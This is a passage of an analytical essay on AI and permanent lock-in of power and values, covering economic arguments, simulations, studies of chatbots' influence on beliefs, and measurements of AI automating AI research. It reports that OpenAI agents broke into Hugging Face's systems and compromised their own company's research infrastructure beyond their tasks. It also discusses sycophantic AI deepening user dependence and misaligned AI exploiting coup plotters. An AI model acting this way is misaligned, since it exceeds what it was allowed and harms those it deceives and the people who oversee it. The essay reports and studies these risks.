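The landed aristocracy failed to keep its power through the Industrial Revolution, according to AI researcher Beren Millidge in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Millidge gives three reasons. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways. The fastest growth happened in new firms that outsiders could not easily identify or buy into. Investors also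 understood the new industries poorly, so the people who ran them kept much of the gain. He expects AI to have the same advantages over human owners.

Readers on LessWrong objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this average omits the families that lost everything to revolution or conquest. Both could be true, since a family can keep a comfortable income long after it loses control of the country. Another reader pointed out that aristocrats had to rely on industrialists who were working for themselves. Aristocrats whose managers and workers wanted only to enrich them might well have kept their position. So Millidge's analogy is strong if AI systems or new founders keep the gains, and much weaker if owners have AI that reliably works for them.

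A more basic problem is that ownership means little unless someone enforces it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds several of them implausible. The argument requires that people remain the main owners of capital and stay able to make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respect property claims of unlimited size. He expects AI systems would soon own nearly all property if they could own any, and if they couldn't, powerful AI might have no reason to respect human ownership. *On owning galaxies* raises the same objection to people who expect to exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies.

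Property law might survive, since AI systems might have learned to follow the law or might find stable property useful. But the economic argument still depends on the political one, because owners are secure only if they control the machines that could take their property, or if the people or systems in control choose to protect them. Without such protection, a shareholder's growing share could be cancelled.

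Voters might also choose to tax fortunes while they still have power. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder because investors could shift their wealth to low-tax countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes the investor nearly a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country, but at a 100% return it takes less than a year. A tax haven that grew this fast might soon be too strong for other countries to punish. Albrecht adds that a tax on capital would probably reduce wages while people still earned them, because savers would fund fewer machines.

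Governments could make ownership less permanent without taking existing fortunes. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) responds to a scenario in which everyone receives a claim to resources in space and the already rich then buy up other people's claims. The post compares this with post-Soviet Russia, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. It suggests making the claims impossible to sell, or distributing only some of the resources at first and the rest in later rounds. One reader replied that people could capture the later rounds by making many copies of themselves. The post is still right that permanent inequality in this scenario would follow from a rule that allows trade and could be changed in advance.

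In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Scott Alexander considers permanent rule by a few rich people unlikely, calling it a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. He doesn't estimate its probability, and the essay is partly a joke at the expense of anxious people in Silicon Valley.

### Outlasting a lifetime

Ageing now limits how long any ruler can stay in power. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

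Whether copies of Stalin would cooperate depends on what he wanted. If he cared above all about the triumph of communism, the copies would share that aim and might work together. If he mainly wanted to be in charge, each copy would want to be the one in charge. Stalin had many of his oldest comrades killed, and each copy would know that the others could do the same to it. He could avoid this problem by altering the copies to obey the original, but then their loyalty would come from the alterations, and any reliably obedient AI system would do just as well.

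Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to care what happens in two hundred years, if they expected to be alive then. A dictator with a normal lifespan would care only for the sake of his family or his cause. MacAskill adds that a long-lived dictator could learn how to stay in power from highly capable AI advisers.

A ruler who did die could choose successors designed to agree with him. Franco chose his own heir and still failed to preserve his regime, because he could judge Juan Carlos only by his words and actions. A regime that could set its successors' values directly would not have that problem. The same technique could protect a fortune from the spendthrift heirs who, in Piketty's account, break up dynasties.

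A generation could preserve its values even without a ruler, by designing its successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science often advances because older scientists die and a younger generation replaces them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If parents chose their children's values, and companies chose the values of AI systems that made up most of the population, each might reasonably prefer values close to their own. Together, their choices could stop this kind of progress even if no one intended it.

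Self-modification, the ability to edit one's own beliefs and preferences, would let living people do the same to themselves. It would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be code or numerical weights, but advances in neuroscience might eventually make it possible for biological people too. MacAskill expects it to appeal to more than just fanatics. A community might pressure its members to prove their commitment by making themselves permanently unable to sympathise with some hated view.

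A ruler who permanently fixed one of his preferences, such as wanting his party to govern, could still notice threats and deal with them. Fixing a belief about the facts would be much more dangerous for him. If he had made himself certain that his economic doctrine was true, or that his bodyguards were loyal, he could no longer learn that he was wrong.

### Rivals, colleagues and disobedient machines

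All of these methods work inside a ruler's own territory. A country surrounded by stronger rivals could use AI to entrench its government, but MacAskill notes that the government would last indefinitely only if the country later dominated the world or could keep a stable share of global power. A leader who spent heavily on loyalty at home might also fall behind a rival who spent the money on growth.

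Members of a small ruling group may also turn on each other. If three people share control of an AI army and any two can overrule the third, two of them have a reason to remove the third and divide his share. With four people, three could remove the fourth, but one of those three would then be next. Whoever expected to be next should refuse to join the plot, so the group of four may hold together. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed games of this kind in 2008 and found that a ruling group can be stable even if its members can't make binding promises. But stability depends on the balance of power between the members, which a death or a new weapon could upset.

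The members could jointly build an AI system to make their promises binding, as rival countries could, but this would work only if each member was sure that nobody had secretly trained it to favour someone else. So although the possibility of secret loyalties makes a coup easier to carry out, it also makes it harder for the plotters to trust each other afterwards.

These rulers would all depend on machines instead of supporters, and the machines might not obey. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who tries to seize power with AI would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to give the AI control of weapons and computers, and they couldn't easily ask outsiders to check it, because outsiders might expose the plot. To check its AI, a lawful government could use thousands of inspectors, rival companies and public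 tests, but a conspiracy of six people would have to rely mostly on the AI systems themselves.

Ball points to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says it showed that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on each other's discoveries in ways their operators did not expect. Those agents were not running a government, and engineers may find a way to prevent such behavior. But if they don't, a ruler who replaced his human guards with AI would depend on systems whose goals he couldn't verify instead of people whose motives he partly understood.

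### Rulers who change their minds

A ruler whom nobody could remove might still decide to give up power. The Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305, and the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V handed over the Netherlands in 1555 and Spain in 1556. But both were in poor health, and a ruler who never aged would not have that reason to retire. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later reflect and hand over power, but he thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

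In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied whether people can foresee how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some participants reported how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 20-year-olds predicted with the changes that 30-year-olds remembered. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

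In another part of the study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. People seemed to overestimate how long their present tastes would last.

The study's main weakness is that it compared different people instead of following the same ones over time. The 30-year-olds may have grown up in more turbulent times than the 20-year-olds, or they may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check their memories, the researchers used an American survey that had measured the same adults' personalities about ten years apart. The changes it recorded were similar to those the study's participants remembered. This suggests that faulty memory didn't explain the personality result, but the check didn't cover values, which matter most for lock-in.

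A second criticism concerns how the study measured change. Suppose someone's liking for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by two points over the next decade. If she has to give a single prediction, "no change" is reasonable because it is midway between the two outcomes. Yet a researcher measuring the size of the change will find that she predicted none and changed by two points. Part of the apparent illusion could therefore be uncertainty about the direction of change. The concert result is harder to explain this way, since people unsure of their future tastes should offer less for a concert ten years away. But some participants may have expected tickets to become more expensive.

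Even if the illusion is real, the study covers only a decade of change in ordinary volunteers, so it can't show what three centuries of absolute power would do to someone. The evidence still gives some reason to distrust a ruler's promise that he will always want what he wants now, which makes a personal dictatorship seem a little less likely to be permanent.

The illusion could also make lock-in more likely. People who believe they have finished changing will see little harm in fixing their values permanently, since they expect to keep them anyway. A ruler who made this mistake would probably still drift from his early aims, but self-modification would let him fix his values in his first year in power and leave him unable to regret it later.

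## Simulations and experiments on AI and fixed beliefs

Beliefs might also become fixed without a ruler or any technology for editing minds. Millions of people now ask the same few language models for advice, and developers train new models partly on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. The paper defines lock-in as a set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish, and its formal model treats this as irreversible. This use of the term is narrower than that of Finnveden and colleagues because the population has to be confident and wrong, so a dictatorship whose subjects all secretly disagreed with it would not count.

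### A model of recycled confidence

In the model, some people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. In each round they take a noisy measurement and combine their own evidence with what others report, giving more weight to more confident reports. The people communicate only with the AI, which pools their estimates and sends everyone the result. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on that person's own earlier estimate. The person therefore counts that estimate twice and reports it back with greater confidence, and the AI counts it again.

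Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means cutting it to a tenth. Beliefs fail to correct themselves if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence multiplies on each trip from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.05, the factor is 0.25 and the recycled confidence dies away. With both at 0.2, the factor is 4, and after ten trips the users' first measurements together carry more than a million times the weight of a user's newest one, so new evidence hardly matters. In the paper's numerical runs, the group reached the truth when the factor was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

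A chatbot may not cross this threshold even with hundreds of millions of users because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the AI divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the factor would equal λ₂, however many users there were. Beliefs would then correct themselves unless people trusted the AI more than its stated confidence warranted.

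The theorem also establishes only that the group will miss the exact truth, possibly by very little. The average of 100 people's independent first measurements is typically off by about a tenth as much as a single measurement. A large error would require many users to share the same mistakes, but users' errors are independent in the model. The basic version also keeps trust fixed, so its users never notice that their private evidence increasingly contradicts the AI. Real users might become suspicious, though flattery could have the opposite effect. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI that sided too readily with its users increased their trust and dependence.

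### Simulated populations

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. Another copy played a trusted expert that read everyone's statements and broadcast a combined view. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two opposed camps with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9.

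The Bayesian model doesn't explain this result, since pooling the opinions of two balanced camps should produce a view near the middle. The move to an extreme may come from how this particular language model summarises opinions or yields to them. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows convergence but doesn't test whether evidence could reverse it.

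Groups of language models can lock into errors in another way. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that started mostly right on factual questions converged on the truth, while groups that started mostly wrong settled confidently on the wrong answer. Groups of 24 did no better than groups of six. Preventing the agents from seeing each other's confidence made no difference, which suggests that they were following the majority rather than responding to inflated confidence, as in the Bayesian model.

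Feedback does not have to eliminate diversity either. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 writers who used AI, and the diversity of their language fell at first and then levelled off. It ended about three times higher when the AI adapted fully to each writer than when it adapted only to the whole group. However, the simulation concerned style rather than beliefs, and a personalised AI could preserve differences between people while making each of them harder to persuade.

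### What people typed into ChatGPT

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over twelve months, collected through a separate website. They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged these in a tree of clusters. Their main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as

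D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log |T|

Here |T| is the size of the whole tree, and |T_uv| is the size of the smallest cluster containing two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. "Baptism" and "communion" might share a small cluster, while "baptism" and "tariffs" might share a very large one. D ranges from 0, if the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. A score of 0.5 corresponds to drawing every concept from a cluster of about 2,300. Because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 0.05 means the typical shared cluster has shrunk by about half.

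The researchers tested whether diversity fell over time and whether its trend turned downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model.

| Test | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Fell | Broadly agree |
| GPT-3.5-turbo conversations over the year | Rose | Mixed |
| Switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Trend turned down | Broadly agree |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Trend turned down | Agree |
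| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Trend turned down | Mostly not significant, one points upward |
| Same heavy users across updates | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | All fell, two significantly |

The paper plots the size of the changes at each switch but gives no figures for them, reporting only their direction and statistical significance. For heavy users, the two measures that changed significantly each fell by about 0.1 per update, a small effect equal to about a seventh of the regression's residual standard deviation. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and conclude that it partially supports their hypothesis.

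They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch is probably related to the new model. But a new model might also write better legal letters and attract more people who need them, or refuse more questions about religion. Either could reduce the diversity of topics without changing anyone's beliefs. Following the same heavy users controls for changes in who uses the site, but not in what they use it for. With only three switches to study, an election or a war near one of them could also distort the result.

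More seriously, the measure counts topics and not opinions. If users stopped discussing twenty moral questions and argued bitterly about one instead, D would fall even though disagreement had grown. The data also don't show whether anything these users wrote influenced the next model, which a feedback loop would require.

### Experiments with people

Earlier experiments tested AI's influence on people directly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, recruited 1,401 participants across their studies. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. "More sad" was correct half the time, but people chose it 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. This happened because a network trained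 on inconsistent answers can make better predictions by favouring the more common answer.

Another 50 people judged new faces, seeing the network's answer only after giving their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% beforehand to 61% in the last of six blocks. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no significant change. When the researchers told people that the network's answers came from a person, the share reached only 55%, so believing that the answers came from an AI seems to have increased their influence.

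In a second task, people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about two, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

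These experiments are good demonstrations that people can absorb an AI system's bias without noticing how much it affects them. But the main experiments ran the feedback loop between people and AI only once. Nobody trained a second network on the more biased answers, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is still an extrapolation. The experiments also don't show how long the bias lasts. It could fade quickly, since participants who began with a slight bias towards "more sad" lost it through practice before they interacted with the AI.

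AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a GPT model that argued against it. The two experiments, with 2,193 people in total, replicated the group's 2024 finding that such conversations weaken belief. In the second, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who discussed something else. Of those who had started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it.

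The researchers also tested why the conversations worked. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoning cut the effect in the first experiment from 10.9 points to 3.8. In a pooled analysis with the 2024 data, the conversations still worked on people who had little trust in AI. These results count against the idea that AI changes minds mainly through blind deference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AI with knowledge from outside the loop could pull people away from lock-in, and the results fit that possibility. But the AI could argue against these conspiracy theories, whereas an AI that shared its users' mistake might have no counterevidence to offer.

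Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the conversation, and other studies disagree about how long AI's influence lasts. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Those who first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal interests over social ones than those who read a fixed AI-written text. The shift was small to moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' values moved in a common direction but did not become detectably more alike. The chatbots were told not to recommend anything, which may explain why the effect was so brief. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and others in which a five-minute chat with a bot designed to change moral judgements changed them for two weeks. *Challenging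 Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested a chatbot that reduced hostility between political camps, but its main effects had gone by a later follow-up.

Networks that mix people and AI may also preserve more variety than networks of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which AI-only networks lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better.

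### Training AI to follow moral change

Developers usually train a model on what people approve of now, so even an AI that learned its lessons perfectly could help to preserve present mistakes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, proposed training AI to follow moral progress instead. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to adapt two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model to each of nine centuries, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They then set three tasks:

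- Follow: keep an AI system's values close to those of each century as they change.
- Predict: match the values of later centuries before seeing them.
- Coevolve: let the AI and the simulated people influence each other, and check whether the people still move towards the values of later centuries.

Simple extrapolation from past values did worse than both keeping up with values as they changed and more elaborate extrapolation. The researchers called these results exploratory, which is fair because nearly all the documents were in English and the models reflected historical values only weakly. The models had also started as modern language models, so the thirteenth-century model had already learned from modern text.

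A more basic problem is that the scoring counts whatever came later as progress. A sixteenth-century AI would get credit for predicting the greater acceptance of the Atlantic slave trade in the seventeenth. Predicting which moral arguments people will find convincing is also the kind of forecast that Popper thought impossible. An AI could avoid both problems by staying open to correction instead of predicting the answer, but the Predict task doesn't reward that.

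The project's first author later co-led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which studies the feedback with real users, whereas Coevolve only simulated it. A year after *ProgressGym*, that paper still described current alignment methods as assuming that AI can't influence human feedback.

### How stable are the models themselves?

An institution that relied on AI to preserve its values would need the AI's own values to remain stable. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers instructed models to favour or oppose benevolence, then asked them 100 questions without repeating the instruction. The effect gradually faded towards neutrality. Values that developers train into a model may be more stable than values from a single instruction, and the daily resets that Finnveden and colleagues suggest would limit this kind of drift. However, an AI judge would need to keep its values stable over far more than 100 questions.

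Models can also change between versions without warning. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) measured how often AI agents gave something to a partner. The rate rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name stayed the same. Some patterns were more stable. For example, a report about the partner still reduced giving. An institution could prevent such changes by keeping its own copy of the weights, so they are a bigger problem for people who rent AI from a company than for a world government that owns it.

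### From months to millennia

Suppose that opinion on some question had narrowed at the start of the WildChat year and stayed narrow throughout. That alone would give 95% confidence only that the hazard rate of a reversal was below about three a year, which is consistent with beliefs lasting four months on average. For a belief to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard rate would have to be about four million times lower than that bound.

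A consensus that arises by accident also has no defenders, so a rival company's model or a sceptical new generation could break it. We therefore learn more from these experiments about how a population might come to share a narrow set of values than about whether anything could keep those values in place. A gradual narrowing could still matter if an institution later made the narrower set permanent.

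Qiu and colleagues want randomised trials, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. A more informative trial would last several years and compare communities using a model regularly retrained on the communities' conversations with communities using a model that never changed. Researchers would track opinions as well as topics, then present strong evidence against a belief each community had come to share and measure how long people took to change their minds. If correction took one month after the first retraining, two after the second and four after the third, the hazard of reversal would be falling, as permanence requires. If it always took about a month, more years of exposure would not strengthen the case for permanence.

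## Measurements of how far people still lead progress

People could keep their beliefs and still lose influence over the future by handing over the work of discovery, the choice of its aims, or the power to stop it. Each of these corresponds to one of the three senses of human-led progress. The most detailed current evidence on them comes from AI research, because the companies that build AI use it heavily and began publishing figures on that use in 2026.

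### Who does the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into its shared programs in May 2026. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, because someone still has to decide what the code should do. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where people play no part. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

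Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. If the odds kept multiplying at the same rate, Claude would lead about 92% by February 2027. But a person supervises all AL4 work by definition, so even a 92% share would not mean that people had lost control of the research.

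Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the ratings were equally inflated every month, that inflation alone would not explain such a steep rise.

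The share of tasks that AI leads can also rise without people doing less. Suppose researchers complete 100 tasks a month, and AI then lets them add 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for. If AI leads only the extra tasks, its share is 26%, although people still lead as many tasks as before.

At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) now work more hours than people do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, or about 76% of all working time. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

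OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded.

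There is less independent evidence on open-ended research, and it is less favorable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The authors may have preferred answers that resembled their own, but they also knew the questions well enough to notice faults that automatic scoring would miss.

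### Has AI made research faster?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the most thorough outside check so far, spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and holding about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and there was some disagreement within its team (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

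The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

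METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but says its estimate of AI's contribution is substantially uncertain.

Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, so I would give its estimate more weight than the company's own index, though the estimate is still partly a judgement that readers have to take on trust.

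Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

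Even if the reports were accurate, individual productivity could rise far more than overall progress. Suppose that AI does 80% of a 100-day project twelve times as fast as before, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project now takes about 27 days, and people's part takes 20 of them, or three-quarters of the time. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the project only five times as fast, because people's part would still take 20 days. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports an example at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

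For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. If each step multiplies research speed by a and difficulty by b, then with other inputs unchanged, the pace after n steps is

(a / b)ⁿ

times the original. With a at 1.5 and b at 1.2, research is about three times as fast after five steps. If the two numbers are reversed, it slows to a third of its original pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but a year of faster progress doesn't reveal whether a will stay larger than b, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

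### Who sets the aims

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its usage data is consistent with this, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But that share may understate the agents' influence on research, because plans take few words and a short recommendation to drop a project could matter more than a large amount of code.

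Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which junior staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced staff design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. People still seem to have better research judgement than models, though their advantage may be shrinking. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what a team should study for a year.

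People's approval of work is weak evidence that they direct it if they can't examine it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. These checks may be a sensible way to catch dangerous behaviour, but they can't show whether the agents are gradually changing what the company studies.

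A company could publish how often its researchers reject an agent's proposals. If rejections became rarer, it could check whether the proposals had improved or the reviewers had become less careful. For example, it could mix some deliberately bad research plans in with the real ones and count how many its staff catch. If they caught fewer each year, they would still have formal authority but would increasingly be approving plans out of habit.

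### Who can stop the work

OpenAI's pauses are the best recent evidence that people can stop AI research. On July 20, 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The staff could therefore act quickly once they understood the problem, but that was about a week after the agents attacked Hugging Face.

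Restricting work on one model didn't stop research for long. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that compute will naturally flow to other uses when new controls restrict it.

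In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training and tool use by its most capable models. Like the summer pause, this was a company's decision about its own work, so it doesn't show whether a government could stop a company that wanted to continue, or whether rivals would stop together. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's call for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development, since a laboratory that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Several other developers supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

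The power to stop also depends on knowing when to use it, so a promise to act at a threshold gives people little control if they can't agree on whether they have reached it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that it had passed that mark, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

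### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society even if AI progressed in small steps and no AI system tried to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. They think the second reason matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen these systems run without people.

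In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI replaced workers, those workers would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what they wanted. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would make them dependent on AI sooner.

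States have a similar reason to serve their citizens, as Ball also argues. Cultures depend on people too, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could sustain and spread ideas without people, an ideology might flourish while harming nearly everyone.

The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying and persuasion, the resulting laws would let them automate further, and voters who relied on AI for news and companionship might find it harder to organise against these companies. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible because people would lose the means to reverse it. Workers whom nobody needs can't gain much by striking, people with little income can't organise an effective boycott, and a government that doesn't depend on its citizens can ignore them.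 Any group that handed decisions back to people would also be at a disadvantage against groups that didn't.

People might notice too late that they are losing control of the economy, because they could become richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet their basic needs.

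Mutual reinforcement leads to a runaway decline, however, only if the links between the systems are strong enough. As an invented example, suppose that automation reduces people's economic influence by 10 points, and that each point they lose in the economy takes away half a point in politics, and vice versa. Their losses would settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each lost point took away nine-tenths of a point in the other system, the economic loss would reach about 53 points. If it took away a full point, the decline would continue until people had no influence left.

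Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The forecast could change the outcome, as in Popper's Oedipus effect. Fear of AI could cause major political conflict well before machines had replaced most workers, and that conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

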